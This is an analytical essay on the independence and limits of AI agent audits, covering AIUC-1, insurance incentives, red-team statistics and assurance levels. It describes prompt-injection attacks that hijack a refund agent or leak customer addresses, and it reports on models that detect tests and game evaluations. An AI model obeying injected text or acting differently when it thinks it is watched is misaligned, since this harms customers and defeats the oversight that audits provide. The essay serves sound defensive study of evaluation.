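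The trial tested all these changes together, so it can't show which of them had the most effect. A pollution reading is also a number that a second technician can check, whereas much of an agent audit is judgement. Injection tests are fairly similar to pollution readings, though, because a second tester could rerun a sample of the attacks against the same configuration and compare the attack success rates.

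Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid the agencies for ratings and could go to a competitor if they disliked the rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies also used poor models of the housing market, so it is hard to say how many of those ratings would have been lower if investors had paid for them. The Gujarat study is stronger evidence because it had a control group.

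### The case against AIUC's structure

The sharpest dispute about independence in agent auditing concerns AIUC. Zeltser calls AIUC's chain of incentives the most consequential question about AIUC-1. He cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who has argued that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells related insurance.

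Writing the standard is the least worrying of AIUC's roles, because companies that buy agents want strict requirements and anyone can read and criticise the standard. AIUC does have a reason to keep requirements easy, since a demanding standard could drive customers away. The companies it certifies also help shape the standard, as its co-founder Rajiv Dattani explained in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host had invested in AIUC. Academic researchers and security leaders at large companies contribute too.

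Accreditation is more of a problem because no outside body checks AIUC's choice of auditors. An audit firm depends on AIUC for its place on the list and on vendors for its fees, so it has little commercial reason to be stricter than either of them wants. The arrangement has improved since the launch, when Insurance Journal (2025) described AIUC itself as testing agents against the standard and did not mention outside auditors. Schellman says it works only as an assessor, not as a consultant. This prevents it from auditing its own advice, but the vendor still chooses and pays it.

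AIUC is less independent of the companies it certifies. Dattani said that AIUC's smallest customer had two or three employees when they began working together, and that AIUC helped it put the required safeguards in place and fix the problems found in testing. AIUC then had to decide whether those fixes were good enough. The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers forbid this kind of help. The help may well have made the company's agent safer, but it makes the certificate weaker evidence for a buyer.

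AIUC also has a financial interest in the outcome. Vendors pay it an annual fee, and its other co-founder, Rune Kvist, accepted the host's estimate of five to six figures as broadly correct. At the end of the year, vendors decide whether to seek certification again. Many also want insurance, so AIUC could lose both a fee and an insurance customer by refusing a certificate.

These premises are well supported, mostly by AIUC's own statements. They show that AIUC has a conflict of interest, but not that it has certified an agent that should have failed. Neither Zeltser nor Mindgard, which repeats Korman's criticism, reports such a case, though outsiders would struggle to find one because vendors control who sees the test results.

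The comparison with credit ratings fits AIUC only partly. A vendor that wants an AIUC-1 certificate can shop around for an auditor but not for a technical tester, because AIUC runs all the tests. That protects the tests from the competition that damaged credit ratings, at least until a rival certificate for agents appears, and Mindgard expects competing standards.

In its July 2026 filing with the Financial Stability Board, AIUC discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance and says it therefore made its recommendations vendor-neutral. It also wants assessors' conflicts of interest to be transparent, whichever framework a financial institution uses. The filing's statement of interest describes AIUC's work on the standard, tests and certificates but omits the insurance, although the founders' main answer to their critics depends on it.

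### Who bears the losses

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them "skin in the game". Kvist argues that Moody's had only its reputation at stake, whereas AIUC will lose money if it lowers its standards and insured agents then cause losses.

Evidence suggests that other companies would bear most of those losses. At its launch, AIUC offered policies covering up to 50 million dollars, backed by outside insurers, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Dattani said AIUC planned to become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies for insurers that carry the risk. AIUC's pay would depend on the insurers' profit from those policies, so it would earn much less, or nothing, after large losses. But Dattani didn't want AIUC to insure agents with its own capital.

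Later accounts fit this plan. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* lists AIUC among three Lloyd's coverholders with AI liability products. A coverholder issues policies on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's. Mindgard writes that AIUC is not a licensed insurer, earns commission, and relies on a partner to pay claims. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the voice company ElevenLabs bought the first policy linked to AIUC-1 and credited "leading insurers" with underwriting it.

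As an invented example of how this affects AIUC's incentives, suppose 50 vendors each pay AIUC $60,000 a year for certification and $100,000 for insurance. AIUC receives $20,000 of each insurance payment as commission if the policies make a profit. One agent then causes an insured loss of $5 million. The insurers pay out as much as they collected in premiums from all 50 vendors, so AIUC loses its $1 million in commission but keeps $3 million in certification fees.

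The risk of losing a million dollars gives AIUC a good reason to test agents properly, and a rating agency would have a smaller direct loss from one bad rating. AIUC could also lose its insurance partners, which Kvist says would put it out of business. The founders' reply therefore has some force, but AIUC's direct loss is limited to its commission, however large the claim.

The reply also doesn't apply to every certificate. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reports that certification comes with underwriting at Lloyd's, but Mindgard says companies may buy the insurance afterwards. If a certified vendor buys no policy, AIUC earns its fee and has no commission at risk. Insurers also lose no money on a security failure that never leads to a claim, such as a leak of addresses that no customer notices.

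Even an insurer with all its own money at stake has different interests from the shop, because it can insure a weak agent at a profit by charging a higher premium. The shop sees only that the agent has a certificate, so an accurate premium would help the shop only if AIUC or the vendor disclosed it.

AIUC's founders say they modeled their company on Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers funded from around 1900 to test electrical products. In Kvist's account, the companies that paid for fire damage also paid for the testing. AIUC has copied only part of that arrangement, because it collects its testing fees from vendors.

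### When the auditor shares the agent's model

Auditors have begun to use AI agents to check entire sets of records instead of samples. Suppose the auditor's agent reviews the emails that a refund agent handled, and both run on the same model. A hidden instruction in an email that caused the refund agent to send out a customer's address may also lead the auditor's agent to find nothing wrong. An auditor with no financial ties to the vendor could therefore still miss the attack.

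Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade independence on three scales from 0 to 3. One is their scale for evidence, which depends on who could have altered the records undetected. The other two concern the auditor:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The model version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting |
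| 1 | A second team with the same reporting line | Tools, guardrails or hosting, but not the model version |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | At most a cloud provider |
| 3 | A regulator, insurer or other third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No AI component, and the auditor has its own route to the data |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An auditor that does not disclose its AI components gets at most 1 on the last scale. Having a person repeat a check by hand largely removes the problem of shared components for that check, because the person shares none with the agent.

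An AIUC-1 audit would probably get a 2 for control, because the vendor hires and pays the auditor. The standard also allows the audit's conclusion to depend on ordinary logs that the vendor could alter, and in that case the overall grade would be no higher than 1.

The case for using a different model rests on a formula for two reviewers who may miss the same fault. If the agent misses a fault with probability *p*<sub>A</sub> and the auditor's AI misses it with probability *p*<sub>B</sub>, the chance that both miss it is

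*p*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)*p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and the misses are unrelated, both miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.44, both miss about 5%. With a correlation of 1, they miss the same 10%, so the second reviewer finds no faults that the first missed.

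Adding reviewers of the same kind helps less than one might expect. If each pair has correlation *ρ*, then *n* reviewers are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of reviewers is equivalent to more than two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Choosing a different vendor's model may therefore add little independence. However, those judges were scoring generated text, and their correlation might differ in an audit.

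In the paper's model, a conventional internal audit finds and reports only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. The model's parameters are assumed, and nobody measured this figure on a real agent. The internal team uses a second agent from the same model family, and 90% of that agent's misses have the same cause as the first agent's. The second agent catches 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed, and the team reports 60% of those, which gives the 5.9%.

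Other plausible assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out any faults that the human auditors find themselves, so it does not show that internal audits miss 94% of faults.

In the same model, changing the AI used for the audit can matter more than hiring an outside auditor. An outside firm that uses the agent's own model family finds and reports 8.9% of the faults in the worst category. An internal team with different AI and better-protected records finds and reports 51.6%, or 30.6% if the different AI is assumed to help less.

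But the model probably underestimates the effect of payment. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an outside firm hired by the audited company reports 90% of the faults it catches. In Gujarat's ordinary system, auditors reported at most about 12% of the plants that exceeded the particulate limit (7 out of every 59). Some auditors may not have measured properly, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, if auditors of agents behaved at all like those in Gujarat, having someone other than the vendor appoint and pay them would add much more than the 8.6 percentage points it adds in the model.

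### Remedies and their costs

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes several safeguards for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. Most of these safeguards could also apply to agent audits.

| Remedy | What it would change | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of financial ties | Buyers can see the conflict | The conflict remains |
| Standard terms of engagement | Vendors can't shop for the easiest audit | Less freedom to fit the audit to the agent |
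| Cooling-off periods | Auditors can't move straight to a client, or back | Fewer skilled people available |
| Assigned auditors with pooled fees | Vendors no longer choose or directly pay | Somebody has to run the pool and set fees |
| Oversight of auditors | Careless auditors can lose their accreditation | Needs funding and authority |
| Mandatory liability insurance | Insurers risk their own capital on the assessment | Premiums, and losses beyond the policy limit |

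Disclosure is the easiest option, and vendors and auditors could start immediately. A small shop choosing an agent would want to know who paid for the audit, whether the auditor or certifier helped with repairs, what else it sells to the vendor, and which AI models it used. But if only one agent is suitable, the shop can do little with the answers.

Whatever the fee arrangement, an auditor may go easy on a vendor that could be a future employer. Cooling-off periods address this temptation, and Brundage and colleagues want them for moves in both directions between auditors and vendors. In agent auditing, they could be a serious burden because few people have the necessary skills. Barring testers only from jobs at companies they recently audited would reduce the temptation without keeping them out of the whole industry.

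Assigning auditors has the best evidence behind it, and AIUC could do it without a new law. It could pick an accredited firm with the right expertise at random and pay it a fixed fee out of what vendors pay for certification. Vendors could no longer pick a lenient auditor, though some might get one who knew less about their kind of agent. AIUC would still have its own interest in issuing certificates, so an outside tester would also need to repeat some of AIUC's tests, as the technicians did in Gujarat.

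Brundage and colleagues propose a permanent non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. A new institution seems excessive for a market as small as agent auditing, and repeating the tests on one certified agent in twenty would be a cheaper start.

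Buyers could also share the cost of an audit. If 100 shops that use the same refund agent each paid 500 dollars, they could hire a tester for 50,000 dollars who had no reason to please the vendor. ISO/IEC would call this second-party work, because the shops are users, but the tester might be freer to criticise than a third party the vendor pays. Organising the shops and getting the vendor to cooperate would be difficult.

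In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published in AI Frontiers, the Institute for Law and AI objects to proposals that would let AI developers select and pay the private organisations that certify them. The institute favours mandatory liability insurance for developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed organisations of this kind. Connecticut has already passed a law that sets up a pilot with up to five of them.

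If lawmakers also required agent vendors to buy liability insurance, premiums would vary widely. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that separate AI liability policies cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand a year, with coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million. The vendor or its customers would bear losses above the limit, so the insurer would have little reason to care about them.

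Insurers also struggle with losses that occur together. If 1,000 vendors use the same model, one new attack could lead to claims from all of them in the same week. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal backstop for catastrophic losses of this kind. The backstop would move part of the cost to taxpayers and give insurers less reason to prevent such losses.

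An insurance requirement would change little if insurers simply accepted a certificate the vendor had paid for. The insurer, which bears the loss, would have to choose the tester or at least repeat some of the tests.

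## What an audit can and cannot establish about remaining risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied and tested its controls. An audit report can describe this risk only as far as the evidence supports. An auditor who writes a short sentence such as "the refund limit works" can easily claim more than they checked.

### Four claims about a control

The auditor of the shop's refund agent could make any of four claims about the 100-dollar limit. Each needs more evidence than the one before it.

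| Claim | Evidence for the refund limit | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists | The payment system's settings | Whether it works |
| It worked when tested | A rejected test refund of 140 dollars | Whether it was on last month |
| It worked throughout a period | The payment system's own record of every refund that year, none above the limit | Next year, and every other risk |
| The agent is safe | Nothing an auditor could collect | |

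AIUC wants evidence of both how a company designed its controls and whether they worked in the live deployment. Depending on the control, this could include configurations, demonstrations, activity logs and monitoring reports. Together, these can support the first three claims.

An auditor can establish the third claim for a limit that ordinary code enforces. Resistance to prompt injection is much harder to establish, because a year of logs may show no successful injection if the defences held, if nobody attacked, or if the shop missed the attacks that worked. For injection, most audits therefore stop at the second claim.

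No audit can establish that an agent is safe, because safety requires the agent's controls to cover every serious risk, including those missing from the auditor's criteria, and to keep working after the audit ends. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that a high grade under their own scheme doesn't certify a system as safe, and that a high grade on a badly designed audit shows only that its irrelevant findings are well supported.

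### What 5,000 clean attempts show

Suppose a tester attacks the agent *n* times and never succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three.

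If all 5,000 attempts fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.06%, or six successes in 10,000 similar encounters. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, but the test can't show that.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often a weak system would pass a red-team test. Its figures are for harmful answers from AI models, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks on an agent.

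| True success rate | Chance that 5,000 attempts all fail | Attempts needed to bring that chance down to about 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost zero | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60.7% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95.1% | 299,572 |

A few hundred attempts are enough to catch most agents that fail 1% of the time, but an agent that fails once in 10,000 attempts will usually pass a test of 5,000. Whether that matters depends on how many such inputs the agent meets in use. At a million a year, it would fail about 100 times.

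These figures assume that attempts are independent, but attempts drawn from a test library rarely are. If the 5,000 attempts consist of 100 variants of each of 50 cases, and all the variants of a case succeed or fail together, the tester has in effect made only 50 attempts. The bound is then about 5.8%, almost 100 times higher.

Most libraries probably fall in between. To correct for this, Kaur uses the formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander apply to correlated reviewers and divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is now the number of variants per case and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 100 variants per case and a correlation of only 0.1, the 5,000 attempts are equivalent to about 460 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 0.65%. The correction is an approximation, but it is much more accurate than treating every variant as independent.

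ElevenLabs writes that its 5,835 tests confirmed its agents' robustness, but doesn't state how many of them the agents passed. Even if the agents passed every test and the tests were all independent, the 14 risk categories averaged only about 417 tests each. The failure rate in a category of that size could still be as high as 0.7%.

A report also has to state what it counts as one attempt. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic gave the model 328 harmful prompts, collected five responses to each, and found at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal for four of the prompts. That is about 1.2% of prompts, but a reader cannot work out what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

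### When the attacker chooses the input

The rule of three works when future encounters resemble the ones in the test, which is a fair assumption for ordinary mistakes. If the tester picks 5,000 past customer messages at random and the agent applies the returns policy correctly to all of them, the shop can expect few mistakes with similar messages next month.

An attacker, however, searches for a message that works and then reuses it. Suppose one message in a million hijacks the agent every time. A random test of 5,000 messages has a 99.5% chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it succeeds on every attempt. The 0.06% bound is correct for random messages, but it doesn't limit this attacker's success rate.

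Kaur makes the same point formally. Failures may be concentrated in inputs that the test almost never samples and attackers almost always choose. A clean result therefore puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use without an extra assumption that links the test to real use.

Human testers resemble real attackers more closely, but their attempts need different statistics. A tester who makes 100 attempts and learns from each one has run a single trial in Kaur's terms, because the attempts aren't independent. *EvalSafetyGap (2026)*, a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, recommends choosing the number of attempts beforehand and reporting how total successes grow as the attempts accumulate. This growth differs between near-duplicates, independent variations and adaptive attacks.

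One such trial can still be strong evidence if the testers usually succeed against weak agents and fail against strong ones. In Kaur's example, testers would break 90% of weak agents and 10% of strong ones, so if they fail, the odds that the agent is strong increase ninefold. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match this evidence if weak agents fail on one prompt in 1,000 and strong agents on one in 2,000. But if the testers would also break 85% of strong agents, their failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

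Having testers attack a system with a known weakness shows how good they are. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. A shop could ask for this success rate and for how long a successful attack took. The time matters because participants in the large injection competitions eventually broke every model, so whether an agent was broken hardly separates good agents from bad ones.

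### Changes, artificial settings and unknown attacks

An audit's conclusions can stop being true when the system changes. Besides the material changes a deployer would notice, Brundage and colleagues describe less visible ones, such as a company relaxing a filter or sending some users to a different model at certain times of day. They warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

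They propose attaching conditions to each conclusion and withdrawing it automatically when a condition no longer holds. Slow-changing matters such as governance would get periodic reviews, major releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would monitor the settings that change fastest. For example, a program could check every night whether the refund agent's live prompt, model version and tool list still match the audited ones. This would catch most changes by the shop or the vendor, but not a model update that the provider released under the same model name.

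Test settings also differ from live ones. A tester may examine a copy of the agent with slightly different filters, or test each part separately and miss how the parts interact. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Real attacks may be closer to the test prompts than ordinary queries are, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks for testing this.

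The people who run a test can be wrong about its setting. In the break-ins that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, the models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, and the models discounted signs that it was real. An agent that acts recklessly because it believes its actions have no real consequences may look worse in a test than in use, or may carry that belief into a live system.

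A deployer can narrow this gap with a limited trial after the audit. The shop might let the agent handle one customer in twenty for a month, with a refund limit of 20 dollars and an employee reading every reply. The trial would reveal ordinary mistakes that did not appear in the test copy, but little about attacks unless somebody attacked during that month.

Unknown types of attack are the hardest of these limits to test for, because testers can only try attacks they know or can invent. The UK government reported in December 2025 that every system AISI had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. Testers can partly estimate the risk by withholding whole families of attacks from the people who build the defences, then trying those attacks on the agent. If the agent resists familiar attacks but often fails against the withheld ones, it will probably do badly against new types of attack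 too.

A control outside the model, such as the refund limit, is better protection because it works even when the attack goes undetected. An auditor who has confirmed that limit can say how much money an attack could cost, even one that nobody has invented yet.

### Models that recognise tests

A test is less informative if the model can detect it, because the model may then give the answer the tester seems to want. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often detect tests.

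AISI has found similar signs. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI based partly on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor (2026) calls this behaviour evaluation gaming and considers it a growing threat to audits. It already undermines the validity of some audits that check whether a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In April, AISI asked readers to interpret the results of its sabotage tests cautiously, because models were becoming more aware of tests and the tests covered a limited range of behaviour. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening.

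The trend isn't uniform. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. One newer model showed less unprompted awareness of the test than an earlier one. That result is mildly reassuring, though a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

Most of this research concerns what a model might do on its own initiative. In an injection test, the attacker is someone else, so the model has less reason to fake good behavior. But a model that suspects it is being tested may treat odd text more warily than it would in normal use, which would make the measured attack success rate too low. The size of this effect in deployed agents is unclear.

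Running more attempts wouldn't solve the problem. If the model infers once that it is being tested and behaves accordingly from then on, all 5,000 results depend on that one inference. Kaur points out that this limits how much auditors can learn from the whole set, much as using 5,000 variants of a single case would.

Tests still work reasonably well. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which introduces Taylor's report, concludes that existing oversight techniques largely work for today's systems, but warns that the properties they rely on may not last. Auditors can also make tests harder to recognise by using realistic orders and tool responses rather than, for example, a database full of customers called "Test User". They can then compare the agent's behaviour in the test with its logged behaviour towards real customers.

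### AI Assurance Levels

Because audits have so many limits, a buyer learns very little from the word "passed" alone. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit gives and which errors it could have missed.

| Level | Typical duration | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Glaring gaps and basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
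| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Negligence and selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

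The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor can query the system and read some internal documents, but accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff and checks that the model being audited is the one customers get. At AAL-3, the auditor has authority to examine any system or decision. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections and several audit teams that share no dependencies.

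Only AAL-1 was achievable when the proposal appeared in January 2026. The proposal projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027. It describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

The AAL scheme was designed for companies that develop the most capable models, so much of it doesn't fit a small shop's refund agent. The shop has no training runs that it could conceal from an auditor, and a 300,000-dollar audit would cost more than most small shops could lose to bad refunds. An AIUC-1 audit, which takes four to ten weeks and relies heavily on the vendor's documents, is closest to an AAL-1 audit in duration and depth. It shouldn't be presented as one, however, because the scheme requires access to things such as several versions of the model.

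The same form of conclusion would work well for audits of deployed agents. The sample conclusion for AAL-1 gives the length of the test and the kind of access along with the result. For example, an auditor could write that in three weeks, with two customer accounts and a copy of the live configuration, the testers found no way to obtain a refund above 100 dollars. A reader can then see what the testers might have missed, such as an attack that needs an employee's account.

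### The case for audits

An audit can reduce risk even if it can't measure what remains. Its most direct benefit is finding faults that a company can fix, as Trail of Bits did for Perplexity's browser before launch. The UK government says that AI developers use the results of AISI's tests to strengthen their safeguards. One ElevenLabs customer has a voice agent that answers questions about property. The agent obtained its AIUC-1 certificate in four weeks, and ElevenLabs credits the tests and resulting repairs with making it safer. ElevenLabs sells the platform the agent runs on and gives no figures, but several weeks of testing and repair probably brought some improvement.

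Clean results also have some value, provided the failure is fairly common. Kaur calculates that 520 clean attempts favour a failure rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1% by about 14 to 1, which is stronger evidence than a single failure in the same test would provide in either direction. A test of modest size can therefore screen out bad agents, though it can't certify that an agent is excellent.

Audits also force companies to write things down. For high-risk uses, AIUC suggests that financial institutions record who owns each control and when any exceptions expire. A company filling in such a record may discover that nobody is responsible for answering the agent's alerts, and can fix this before the audit.

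Shared criteria should eventually let buyers compare agents, but the published evidence is still too limited. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that included exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents described how far the trials depended on one another.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to treat an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents. He suggests looking hardest at the tests behind the safety and society requirements, because some of those requirements depend on judgement and a company can satisfy them with documents alone.

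### Whether audited agents have fewer incidents

Nobody appears to have published data linking audits or certificates of AI agents to fewer incidents. The closest figure comes from AISI's tests of model safeguards. According to the UK government, the time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. This measures resistance in a test rather than real-world harm, and the developers might have made much of the improvement without AISI's help.

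The Gujarat trial showed that better audits can change what audited companies do, which is a reason to think that well-designed agent audits could reduce harm. But the trial compared two ways of auditing factories and measured pollution, so a shop can't use its results to estimate how much safer a certified agent is.

A simple comparison of certified and uncertified agents would be misleading, because careful vendors are more likely to seek a certificate. Their agents might have fewer incidents even if the audit changed nothing. Vendors that monitor their agents well may also find and report more incidents, which would make certification look harmful.

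Measuring whether certification reduces serious incidents would also require a large sample. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 4,670 trials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. If 1% of uncertified agents had a serious incident each year and certification halved that share, researchers would need to follow about 4,670 certified agents and 4,670 uncertified ones for a year. AIUC-1 is far too new to have produced a certified group that large.

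With better incident records, researchers could study individual controls long before they had enough data to judge whole certificates. AIUC has asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage a common way of classifying incidents and near misses, which would record the cause, the consequence, the time to detection and the control that limited the loss. Such records would show, for example, if a refund limit had stopped 30 hijacked agents from paying out large sums.

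### Who accepts the remaining risk

AIUC rightly leaves the deployer to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. An auditor who accepted it would have to judge its own decision at the next audit, and a vendor doesn't know how large a loss the deployer could survive.

A named person should make the decision, and it should have limits. The options AIUC lists are to approve the use, approve it with conditions, restrict it, suspend it or retire the agent. The shop's owner might accept up to $1,000 a day in undeserved refunds for six months if an employee answers every alert within an hour. The owner would revisit the decision sooner if the model or tools changed. At a bank, a separate team would first challenge the decision-maker's reasoning. A small shop has no such team, but it could ask an outside adviser to read the audit report and argue against approval.

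The owner can accept only the risks that somebody has told her about. If the vendor shows her the certificate but not the open findings, she hasn't made an informed decision about them. The auditor remains responsible for accurately describing what the audit found and what it left out, and the vendor is responsible for passing that on.

Some of the remaining risk also falls on people who never agreed to it. The shop bears the cost of a bad refund, but if the agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, much of the harm falls on the customer. AIUC lists access to sensitive data and whether an action can be reversed among the factors that affect how serious a use is. The shop can absorb or recover 100 dollars, but it can't take back an address, so the owner should restrict the email tool before launch instead of accepting that risk on her customers' behalf.
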